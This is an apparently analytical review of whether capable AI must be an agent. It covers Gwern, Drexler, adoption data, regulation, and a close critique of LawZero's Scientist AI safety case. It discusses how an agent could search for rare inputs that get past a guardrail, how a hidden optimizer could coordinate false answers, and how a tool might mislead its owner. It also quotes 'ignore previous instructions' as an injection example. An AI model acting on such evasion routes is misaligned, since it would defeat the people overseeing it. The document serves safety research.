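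The person using a tool may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 teams increasingly won because the opposing team's human made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. People who rarely overrule a machine also lose the skill to do so, like drivers who have followed satellite navigation for years.

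The case for removing people is unusually strong in chess, because a bad move can only lose a game. Elsewhere, a company has to compare the cost of a human reviewer with the cost of the errors she catches. Suppose her half hour costs £15, and 2% of unreviewed jobs contain an error that would cost £1,000. If she catches every error, she saves an average of £20 per job and is worth keeping. If a better model halves the error rate, she saves only £10, and the company does better without her unless the errors do harm that it doesn't pay for. If each error cost £100,000, she would be worth her wages until the error rate fell to 0.015%. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some places, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

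Competition can also turn a system that only displays suggestions into an agent. YouTube's recommendation system used to predict which video a user would watch next. YouTube then switched to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that rewards recommendations for what users go on to do. Gwern quotes a 2019 talk in which the project's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and explained that it could lead users "toward a different state". The new system still only displays suggestions, but it is trained to choose them for their effects on users.

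Gwern suspects that something similar is true of Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool. He assumes that Google constantly tests versions of the app and keeps the ones people use most, though he gives no direct evidence. If he is right, this testing selects the app for its effects on drivers, much as the bank forecasting company selected the program that caused the most predictable failures. The route calculation inside the app could still work as Karnofsky described.

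### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's more ambitious claim is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. He argues that a system learns better when it chooses its own data, experiments and computation than when it has to work with whatever it receives.

A system that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose a chemical becomes toxic to cells at some unknown dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and each test reveals only whether one dose is toxic. A system that chooses the doses can test the middle of the remaining range each time, so ten tests narrow it to about 1 milligram. With random doses, getting as close would take about 2,000 tests on average. For an acceptable error of ε, the number of tests grows in proportion to log(1/ε) when the system chooses the doses and to 1/ε when they are random.

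Records of expert behavior also leave out situations that experts avoid. Go players avoid certain hopeless chasing sequences, called ladders, so a program trained only on their games may respond badly when an opponent plays one. AlphaGo began as a predictor of human moves, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. In those games it could try positions that no human game contained and get the result.

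These examples make a good case for letting a system choose what it learns from, but they don't show that the finished system has to be an agent. In the toxicity case, the program could name each dose and a technician could decide whether to test it, as Karnofsky suggested for a tool that needs more data. Approving ten doses would take little effort. AlphaGo needed far too many games for anyone to approve each move, but it played them on a simulated board, where a bad move harms nobody. A developer could train a system this way and then use it only to suggest moves.

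Gwern also counts many things as agency, including attention mechanisms, which let a network concentrate its computation on some parts of its input. Attention clearly helps, and nearly every language model uses it, but a network that weighs some words in a sentence more heavily than others is not thereby choosing outputs for their effects on the world. As with A* search, a system can direct its computation without having a goal outside that computation.

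Language models have since provided evidence both for and against Gwern's argument. Pretraining gave them broad knowledge from a fixed collection of text, without letting them choose examples or run experiments. His argument would lead one to expect less from a passive learner, although he does call reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Developers then added reinforcement learning to make the models better at long tasks, which is where he expects it to help most.

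He also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool. Agents therefore include tools as a special case, and on any task

best agent's score ≥ best tool's score.

The necessity claim requires a different inequality:

best tool's score < required level.

Suppose a hospital needs a program that reads at least 95% of scans correctly. If the best tool reads 97% correctly and the best agent 99%, Gwern's inequality holds, but the hospital can still use the tool. His proof compares tools with agents but doesn't show how good either is.

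The proof also depends on conditions that Gwern states. The agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. He adds that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train, so a developer with a fixed budget might get a better system by building a tool. Someone could also accept the whole proof and still think the best tools and agents are equally intelligent.

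The proof is more useful as support for the claim that competition pushes people to turn tools into agents, since a small advantage is enough to win business in some markets. A trading firm whose program is right 97% of the time may lose its business to a rival whose program is right 99%. The hospital has no such rival and may prefer the program that can't change a prescription.

### When the best plan is an agent

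In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong argues that a tool might recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose its owner asks for the best plan to achieve some goal with his resources, such as money, energy and influence. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

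If a shopkeeper asks a language model for the cheapest way to answer customers' emails overnight, it may well suggest connecting a language model to the inbox. This is sensible advice, and the model can give it without wanting to be connected to anything.

Armstrong argues that the plan could also be harder to recognise. It might turn the tool into an agent only as a side effect, copy the tool's software into another machine, or lead the owner to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. A commenter objected that a tool given a limited task and told to stop afterwards would not create an agent that carries on. The reply was that a tool can still suggest a plan to build an agent and then stop.

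The word "want" in Armstrong's title is misleading. Armstrong suggests that the tool might mislead its owner about the plan, depending on how people programmed its preferences. But a system that chose its reports for their effects on the owner would have been an agent from the start.

An owner who doesn't want an agent can reject the plan, or tell the tool to leave itself out of its plans. He would get a worse plan than a less careful competitor would, and the instruction might not rule out a plan that creates an agent indirectly. Armstrong acknowledges that his argument is certain only in a toy case and that finding out how far it generalises is a much longer project. If it does generalise, honest advice from tools will add to the pressure that Gwern describes.

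### Many limited systems

People would have less reason to build powerful agents if they could get the same work from a collection of limited systems. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that they can. In his model, comprehensive AI services, each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services may be agents in a modest way, as a self-driving car is. One service develops new services, so the collection can keep growing until it covers everything a single general agent could do.

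Drexler's most detailed example is cancer research. Other writers had worried that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to test drugs on. Drexler points out that medical research consists of many jobs, including modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and treating patients. Separate systems could do these jobs, so nobody would have to give the whole task to one system. Some systems could look for faults in what others propose, and doctors, regulators and patients would keep their present roles.

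Drexler accepts that the need for speed will push people to hand over tactical decisions, such as those in missile defence and share trading. But he expects them to keep strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed. Amdahl's law supports this view. If a company's board spends a week choosing a plan that takes a year to carry out, removing the board saves only about 2% of the time. Drexler adds that a system able to make excellent decisions could just as well suggest excellent options, and that people can approve in advance a strategy that allows very fast responses.

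Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed these ideas with Drexler, was sceptical of them. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments, for example, Ngo had to keep his overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how several services would share that job.

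Ngo also doubts that executives would keep their authority. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on how another carries it out, the company has no reason to employ her, even if her involvement takes very little time. The remaining systems might then merge into one with an open-ended goal like maximising shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

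Even without such a merger, something has to choose which services to use for a new task. Ngo imagines an overseer service trained to do this. It would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods, so it could hardly be as narrow as a translation service. In practice, the overseer could be the loop at the start of this section, with a model whose commands call the other services. If that model pursued a goal, it could use all the services to reach that goal, however limited each one was.

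Drexler writes that connected services could develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he calls for more research on how to prevent it. He also expects people to build general agents unless someone actively stops them. He argues that such agents are unnecessary, which counts against the claim that capable AI systems have to be agents but leaves much of the claim that there is pressure towards agents intact.

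In 2019 he saw little reason to train a single system on radically different tasks, and expected broad ability to come from combining specialised parts. That expectation has not held up well, since a single model can now translate a contract, write a program and plan a holiday. Companies do still use these general models for many bounded jobs, so he predicted the services more accurately than the systems that provide them.

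People have little reason to turn narrow scientific systems into agents. Biologists widely use AlphaFold to predict protein shapes, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learned forecasting model alongside its physics-based one since 2025. Scientists in both fields had large collections of past measurements to train these models on, and they can check new predictions against reality. A biologist who wants to know the shape of a protein gains little from a predictor that can also send emails. Removing people from the prediction step also wouldn't make new medicines arrive much sooner, because clinical trials take years whichever system picks the compound.

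Narrow tools like AlphaFold should remain competitive as long as the question stays fixed and existing data can answer it. Gwern's argument about learning applies once progress depends on choosing new experiments. An agent may then have the advantage, but it can call a protein predictor, so the spread of agents could increase the use of narrow tools. AlphaFold's success is therefore weak evidence that a *general* system that never acts could compete with agents.

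### How far adoption has gone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the pressure works much more slowly than many people expect. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on their joint work, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from its development into products and from the spread of those products. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) announced a talk in which he would explain why even transformative effects of AI should unfold slowly.

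Reliability is one reason for the gap. As the Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports, Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability is lagging behind. Suppose an agent books nine trips out of ten correctly. If it fails only on trips with three or more stops, the traveller can check just those. If its failures are unpredictable, she has to check every booking, and the agent saves her much less time. Long tasks make this worse. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time.

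Surveys from 2025 are consistent with slow adoption. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption due to reliability concerns* (Breunig, 2025) compares several of them and finds that companies were buying many ready-made AI applications but having little success with their own. Very few of the agents they built got past the pilot stage. The computer scientist Cal Newport reached a similar conclusion in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, calling it a failure that 2025 had not become the "Year of the AI Agent".

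The use of agents was still limited in 2026. Tian's *A Data-Driven Explanation* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that organisations were adopting more AI overall, but agent deployment remained below 10% in almost all business functions.

Programming is the clear exception. Tian says coding agents complete real work from start to finish, and knows many people who no longer open a code editor. The second observation is anecdotal, and we can't infer from it how carefully those people review the agents' work.

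A reviewer is less necessary in coding because the agent can run tests to find many of its own errors, and developers can usually undo a bad change before it reaches customers. Few tests can detect whether an agent's email has offended a client, and the agent can't take the email back. If this explains the difference, agents should spread first to work where mistakes are easy to detect and undo, then to other work as they become more reliable.

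Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control and to spend a growing share of their work directing and supervising AI systems. This answers Gwern better than having a person review every step would, because a supervisor can set a spending limit, watch for unusual behaviour and stop the system without slowing it down much. However, a supervised agent is still an agent, so their prediction is more about how safely people will use agents than whether they will build them.

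*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that they infer too much from the slow start. It argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make AI an ordinary tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. The adoption figures can't settle this disagreement because they don't show what will happen once agents are reliable. They do show that people are handing over control in some kinds of work, though more slowly than Gwern's argument might suggest.

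### Rules against autonomy

If the pressure to turn tools into agents is real, people who want to keep AI systems as tools will need rules as well as good designs. Mitchell and colleagues would prohibit systems at their fifth level, which can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. At the lower levels, developers control which functions a system can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. A system that writes its own code can get around such restrictions in ways its developers never considered.

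They base this on a review of product descriptions, surveys, news reports and earlier research, and they list the benefits and risks of each level. They conclude that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people hand over more control. Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only because they compared different warning systems.

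The review identifies ways autonomy can go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does. Mitchell and colleagues also find no clear benefit in fully autonomous agents, a conclusion that is harder to defend now that coding agents are the most successful kind of agent. Whether their rule would forbid a coding agent depends on how the phrase "beyond limits set in advance" is read. The rule would probably allow an agent that runs its code on an isolated computer, as long as the agent can't get out. Several incidents in 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, give reason to doubt that isolation always works, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar cases may go unreported.

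In any case, the rule would not keep AI systems as tools. It would still allow a multi-step agent that books trips through functions its developers wrote, even though that agent chooses its actions to bring about an outcome. Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep some control over agents, which is a more modest aim than doing without agents.

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, proposed a different line in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He objects to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but would allow systems with only one or two of these. His proposal would allow AlphaFold because it is narrow, and might allow a very capable general assistant that didn't act by itself. To enforce this, he recommends limits on the computing power for training and running models,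 and stricter legal liability for systems that combine all three.

Computing power is much easier to measure than autonomy, which makes Aguirre's limits on computing power more practical than a direct ban on agents. But a general, highly intelligent tool would need only a short loop of code to become the combination he wants to prevent. The limits would have to be low enough to rule out such tools too, or someone would have to control what people build around them.

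Narayanan and Kapoor oppose extraordinary restrictions on what companies can release. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they discuss the drawbacks of such restrictions and recommend making society more resilient instead, though they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for this. Resilience works even when somebody breaks the rules. For example, a bank that can detect and reverse fraudulent payments is safer whether a person or an agent sends them.

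Enforcement also depends on who runs the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can monitor its customers' requests and cut off those who build forbidden agents, though it may not see what their scaffolds do with the replies. If anyone can download the model, the company can do neither, and would have to rely on the law to deter people from turning it into an agent.

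## A design for a capable predictor without goals of its own

The most developed design for a capable system without goals is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They want developers to train a system to explain the world instead of acting in it or imitating people. They are more worried about imitation than Cohen and Hutter are, although Cohen worked on both papers. They argue that even a system with only ordinary human flaws could be dangerous if it ran many copies of itself that exchanged information much faster than people can.

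The proposed system has two parts. One generates theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to help scientists with research, check the actions an AI agent proposes, and help researchers build more intelligent systems safely.

Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The 2025 proposal contains no equations, but in July 2026 LawZero's researchers published a mathematical safety case for the system's central component, the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the safety case for general readers. A working Predictor would refute the necessity claim for whatever level of capability it reached, and would show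 that developers can avoid the tendency of the usual training methods to produce agents.

### Separating facts from claims

A language model trained on the sentence "our reserves are ample" becomes more likely to write it. LawZero's researchers want to rewrite the data before training, in a step they call epistemic contextualization. A program turns each source into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said what, where and when. For example, "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'". If the program works correctly, every record is true, even when the claim inside it is false.

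This should also make the system harder to hijack. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor receives a record that the page contained them and has no reason to treat them as an instruction.

Most text contains only claims, so separating claims from facts doesn't by itself teach the Predictor which claims are true. Whenever a record says that someone asserted X, training also has the Predictor assign a probability to "X is true" as one possible explanation of why the person said it. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes this explanation and others. Nobody tells the Predictor whether X is true, but its estimate should improve because a good estimate helps it predict other records.

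LawZero's researchers expect facts to make better explanations than habits of speech, because one fact can explain many records. If a drug lowers blood pressure, that explains a journal article, a patient's diary and a series of hospital measurements. They present this as an assumption to test, and it is most plausible in subjects where measurements exist.

### Will the bank fail?

Consider again the bank that fails with probability 10% if its customers see a low forecast and 99% if they see a high one. A user asks the Predictor how likely the bank is to fail this year. The training data include a statement by the bank's chief executive that its reserves are ample. Suppose the Predictor starts with a 70% probability that this is true, and expects him to say it 95% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it isn't. Bayes' rule then gives

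(0.7 × 0.95) ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.73.

His statement hardly changes the estimate, because he had a reason to make it whether or not the reserves were ample. Another record shows that the bank borrowed from the central bank on twelve nights in one month. If 10% of banks with ample reserves borrow that often and 60% of other banks do, the probability that the reserves are ample falls to about 32%.

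The probability that remains after all the records have had their effect is called the Bayesian posterior. To define it, one starts with a very broad set of possible explanations, gives simpler ones more weight, and then reweights each by how well it predicts the data. LawZero's researchers require a training objective that reaches its minimum only at this posterior. Suppose the Predictor puts the chance of failure at 2% if the reserves are ample and 14% if they aren't. Its answer is then

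0.32 × 2% + 0.68 × 14% ≈ 10%.

A scaffold decides what to publish. It asks the Predictor what would happen if the system published some number q, and looks for a forecast that would still be right after people had read it:

q = Q(the bank fails, if the system publishes q),

where Q is the Predictor's probability. Both 10% and 99% satisfy this equation. In the 2025 proposal, the Predictor could avoid the problem by forecasting for an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, much like Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle. In the 2026 version, the scaffold takes the forecast's influence into account and picks one of the consistent answers by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful one.

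The last step is the guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate how much publishing the forecast would raise the risk of harm. The designers name a harmful event, here the bank's failure, and the guardrail compares its log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), with and without the forecast. If the system publishes nothing, the bank fails with probability 10%, and the log-odds are about −2.2. Publishing 10% leaves them unchanged, but publishing 99% raises them by 6.8. If the designers limit the increase to 0.5, which would let a risk of 10% rise to about 15%, the guardrail releases the 10% forecast and blocks the 99% forecast.

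The scaffold has selected an output for its effects, as an agent does. The designers accept this because the rule is in code that people can read and change. LawZero likewise assigns searches and tool use to separate code that people can audit. Only the Predictor is supposed to have no preference about what happens.

Hubinger and colleagues warned that a language model may predict what a malign AI would write. Asking the Predictor whether a statement is true also avoids this danger. If asked about a proposal for making AI safe, it would give the probability that the proposal works. But a person or another AI would still have to write the proposal, and that AI could be malign.

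### Training without feedback from the world

If the bank survives the year, developers can add this fact to the data for a later training run, but they can't reward the Predictor for having kept the bank open. They also have to choose between versions using only the fixed collection of data. If they released several versions and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often, they could end up with a forecaster that ruins banks.

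This method, called consequence-invariant training, lets the Predictor learn about consequences, including that a forecast of 99% would cause a panic, and penalises it for wrong answers about them. But no version of the Predictor scores better because a panic did or didn't happen.

Developers might follow this rule and still use an objective that happens to favour certain outcomes. LawZero's researchers therefore add a formal symmetry condition. If two futures are equally probable given everything fixed beforehand, swapping them should not affect training.

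They illustrate the idea with a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. The probability that it moves right equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in this range is accurate. A Predictor could therefore steer the counter towards 5 by forecasting 75% when the counter is below 5 and 25% when it is above.

A Predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't do this. If it forecasts 75% when the counter is at 3, it must forecast 25% when the counter is at −3, which pushes the counter away from 5. But it could still pull the counter towards 0, since swapping left and right leaves 0 unchanged.

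The researchers acknowledge this gap. They say the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and can be described in the Predictor's language, but they don't analyse this. Few real choices are as symmetrical as left and right. A bank's survival and its failure differ in probability and in nearly all their consequences, so the condition may not stop a Predictor from favouring one of them. The condition is also hard to test from a system's behaviour, and how exactly it relates to the simpler rule against feedback is still an open question.

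### The main bound

A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be honest, but real training stops short of that, and the remaining errors might be the very ones that let harm through. LawZero's researchers call a Predictor dangerous if, compared with a system that never answers, using it with its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen limit over the whole period of use.

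The argument sorts Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, the measure of error that training reduces. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, counted among networks with random weights before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in a band. At every point in training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies this share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. This bound holds whichever band the trained Predictor falls into, so it also holds for the average over all bands.

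The bound is useful only if there are good reasons to think C × R is small. If C were a billion in this example, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

The case for a small R is that serious harm usually requires many errors that combine to cause it. Suppose the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and making 100 healthy users severely ill would take 100 bad replies to each. If 1% of Predictors would wrongly approve any given bad reply, and the errors are independent, the share that would approve all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

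LawZero's researchers offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice, one mistaken belief, such as the belief that agreeing with a user never does harm, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a thousand had this belief, R would be at least one in a thousand, no matter how many replies the harm required.

The guardrail could fail simply because the Predictor has learned too little. It blocks a reply only if the Predictor predicts more harm from sending it than from withholding it. A Predictor that has learned nothing about mental health may predict no difference and approve everything. Such networks are common before training, and R is the share in the *worst* band. This matters little when the guardrail checks only the Predictor's own answers, because such a Predictor has little influence to misuse. It matters more when the guardrail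 checks a capable agent, so a convincing argument for that use would have to exclude bands with high loss.

The case for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal favouring dangerous Predictors. But training can favour some networks over others with the same loss. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training tends to favour compact procedures, which may include planning towards a goal. If a goal-directed network were an especially compact way to reach a low loss, training could make such networks far more common even without feedback from the world.

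LawZero's researchers reply that the features training responds to would have to identify the dangerous networks by accident. They suggest testing this by comparing networks with equal loss to see whether features such as gradient size predict which ones have some harmless stand-in for danger. If such features do predict this, C may be large.

Measuring R directly is harder, because a network with random weights almost never has a loss as low as a trained network's. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

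### Ten directions out of ten thousand

The safety case includes an idealised calculation of how rare dangerous Predictors might be. It treats each way a Predictor can differ from the posterior as a direction in a space, and a loss band as a sphere centred on the posterior. Only a few directions matter for the harm. A Predictor's harm score is the share of its squared deviation in those directions, and it counts as dangerous if this score reaches a threshold.

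Suppose 10 of 10,000 directions are relevant to the harm, and the threshold is 0.01. The average score is 10 ÷ 10,000, or 0.001, so a Predictor must score at least ten times the average to be dangerous. The scores follow a beta distribution, under which about 4 in 10¹⁷ Predictors reach the threshold.

The safety case also gives a simpler formula for an upper limit on this share, but it contains a mistake. It puts two quantities in the wrong order and yields about 3 × 10⁻³¹, which is smaller than the exact share it is supposed to limit. The standard formula, with p for the average score and t for the threshold, is

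exp(−5,000 × [p ln(p ÷ t) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − t))]) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵,

where 5,000 is half the number of directions. The mistake does little damage to the argument, since the corrected limit is still tiny. There may also be many different ways to cause the same harm, but even a million of them would raise the exact share to no more than 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

The weak point is the assumption of a sphere, which implies that errors of the same size raise the loss equally in every direction. A real loss may be nearly flat in some directions, so that even large errors there barely raise it. Suppose errors in the 10 harmful directions raise the loss a quarter as much as errors in other directions. Predictors in the same band then stray about twice as far in the harmful directions, and about 0.5% of them reach the threshold. If those errors raise the loss a tenth as much, about 43% do.

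LawZero's researchers point out this weakness themselves. It is realistic because ordinary data contain few examples of rare disasters, so a Predictor that is wrong about them may be penalized very little. Their design reserves at least a fixed share of training for questions about harm, so that training penalizes these errors. They don't say how large the share would have to be.

### What the safety case proves and what it assumes

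The formal results depend on several premises that the researchers support with informal arguments or simply require.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior satisfies the symmetry condition | Proved |
| A Predictor that approaches the posterior on the questions people ask will be wrongly confident on a vanishing share of them | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if C limits what training does in every band |
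| Training brings the Predictor close to the posterior | Assumed |
| "X is true" comes to mean what people mean by it | Assumed, with informal support |
| R is small for realistic harms | Argued informally |
| C is small | Argued informally |
| A guarded system that used the exact posterior would be safe over its whole period of use | Assumed |
| Nobody chose the data or the starting probabilities to steer the result | Assumed |

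The assumption about the exact posterior is easy to overlook because an honest system sounds safe. The guardrail also checks only one answer at a time. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4 would all pass a limit of 0.5, but if their effects added up, they would raise the risk from 10% to 86%. Designers would therefore need to limit the total too. They also have to specify the harmful event, and even a perfect estimate of its probability doesn't show whether they chose the right one.

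### Hidden optimizers and hidden knowledge

A learned optimizer might develop inside the Predictor even if training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its predictions. Forecasting people's behaviour requires the ability to plan, and the optimizer might use that ability to pursue a goal of its own.

LawZero's researchers reply that the cause of the errors doesn't matter, because a hidden optimizer could do serious harm only through a pattern of false answers that gets past the guardrail, and the bound already covers such patterns. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a scheme that spans many questions harder to carry out.

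Lack of memory is only a partial defence, because every answer comes from the same weights. An optimizer could follow a fixed rule, such as underestimating harm whenever a certain kind of plan appears, and its answers would be coordinated without any communication. Whether training would produce such a rule is again a question about C. The bound also limits only harm, so a Predictor might contain a goal and still count as safe if it answered honestly enough.

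A related problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, is that a network's answers may leave out information it has computed internally. Suppose the bank's accounts contain a fraud too subtle for any auditor to notice. The Predictor might detect the fraud in its hidden layers, yet have learned to treat "the accounts are honest" as meaning "a careful auditor would call the accounts honest". If nobody ever uncovers such frauds, both meanings fit the records equally well.

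The researchers expect the system to learn the ordinary meaning of words because the same words have to work across paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and a special meaning would make the overall explanation longer. The Explainer must also state its reasons as sentences, and the Predictor gives each sentence a probability, so a user can ask about any step. The researchers accept that this only partly solves the problem, since a network may contain beliefs that it can't put into words. A guardrail for AI agents would often have to judge what people or AI systems intend, and the defence is weakest for these questions because nobody can measure an intention directly.

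### Working with an approximation

No computer could calculate the exact posterior over every explanation of so much data, so the Predictor has to approximate it. LawZero's researchers argue that a poor approximation makes the Predictor less accurate but doesn't reward it for steering the world. Users can also leave a margin for error. If the Predictor's estimates are usually within 0.02 of the posterior, an estimate of 0.05 means the posterior is probably below 0.07. When the uncertainty is too large, the system should decline to answer.

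Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution, the posterior, and more computation should bring the Predictor closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computation. Their expectation is reasonable if training does approach the posterior, but the 2026 safety case gives no way to calculate how far a real Predictor would be from it.

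The guarantee of accuracy also covers only typical questions. A Predictor could be confidently wrong about a rare one, and an agent that wants its plan approved has a reason to search for such questions. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. An agent that can submit millions of variations would probably find that plan, even though a person probably never would. LawZero's researchers say their results don't cover such attacks, although they expect contextualization to give some protection. This is a serious limitation for a system whose main near-term use may be to check untrusted agents.

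### Keeping up with agents

Gwern argued that agents learn better than tools because they choose their own data. Scientist AI's designers reply that choosing an experiment doesn't require a learned agent. To find a chemical's toxic dose, the scaffold could query the Predictor for the probability that each dose is toxic, then test the dose whose probability is closest to 50%, which is the most informative choice. The scaffold would then need no more tests than an agent.

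The scaffold could also search the web or run programs and give the results to the Predictor as contextualized records. If developers train a component to choose searches, they should reward it only for improving the Predictor's accuracy on its training objective. Training the Predictor itself by trial and error on real tasks would bring back the feedback that the design removes, so the safety argument would no longer apply.

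This restriction could make the system worse at long tasks, since outcome-based training has helped current models become good at them. The safety case also assumes that developers don't start from an existing language model, so they would have to pay for all of the training. They could in principle use the same data and computing power as for an ordinary model. The researchers argue that nothing essential is lost, because one can recover ordinary text prediction by asking which word a given author would write next, but they haven't shown this in practice. They say experiments starting from an existing model could still provide evidence about the approach.

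According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio wants to demonstrate the method with open-source models first, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading systems. He thinks a guardrail has to be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors. If he is right, the guardrail's developers have to keep up with the companies that build agents, without some of the training methods those companies can use.

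LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. This should help with the experiments that the safety case leaves for future work, including tests of whether contextualization works and whether the Predictor becomes cautious where it should. Until such tests succeed on a large model, the case for Scientist AI's safety is more developed than the case for its capability.

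### An agent built on the Predictor

LawZero's researchers say their guarantees don't stop anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent. A scaffold could get a list of possible actions from an ordinary language model, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve some goal, and carry out the best one, replacing "display" with "execute" in Karnofsky's terms.

The design might even make such an agent more effective. A fraudster's scaffold could query the Predictor for the email most likely to persuade a particular pensioner to send money, and the Predictor would return a well-calibrated answer. The guardrail should block the request if its designers included fraud among the harmful events, but anyone with the weights could run the Predictor without the guardrail.

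This arrangement helps a developer who wants a safe agent, because the goal is written in the scaffold, where people can read it, and the Predictor can estimate the harm of each action before the scaffold carries it out. The researchers leave to future work whether such agents are safe and whether the guarantees still hold when several Predictors interact.

Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio is now convinced that people can build AI systems without hidden goals, but that he also wants strong governance because even a safe method could be misused. He acknowledges that most leading laboratories are still pursuing autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs.
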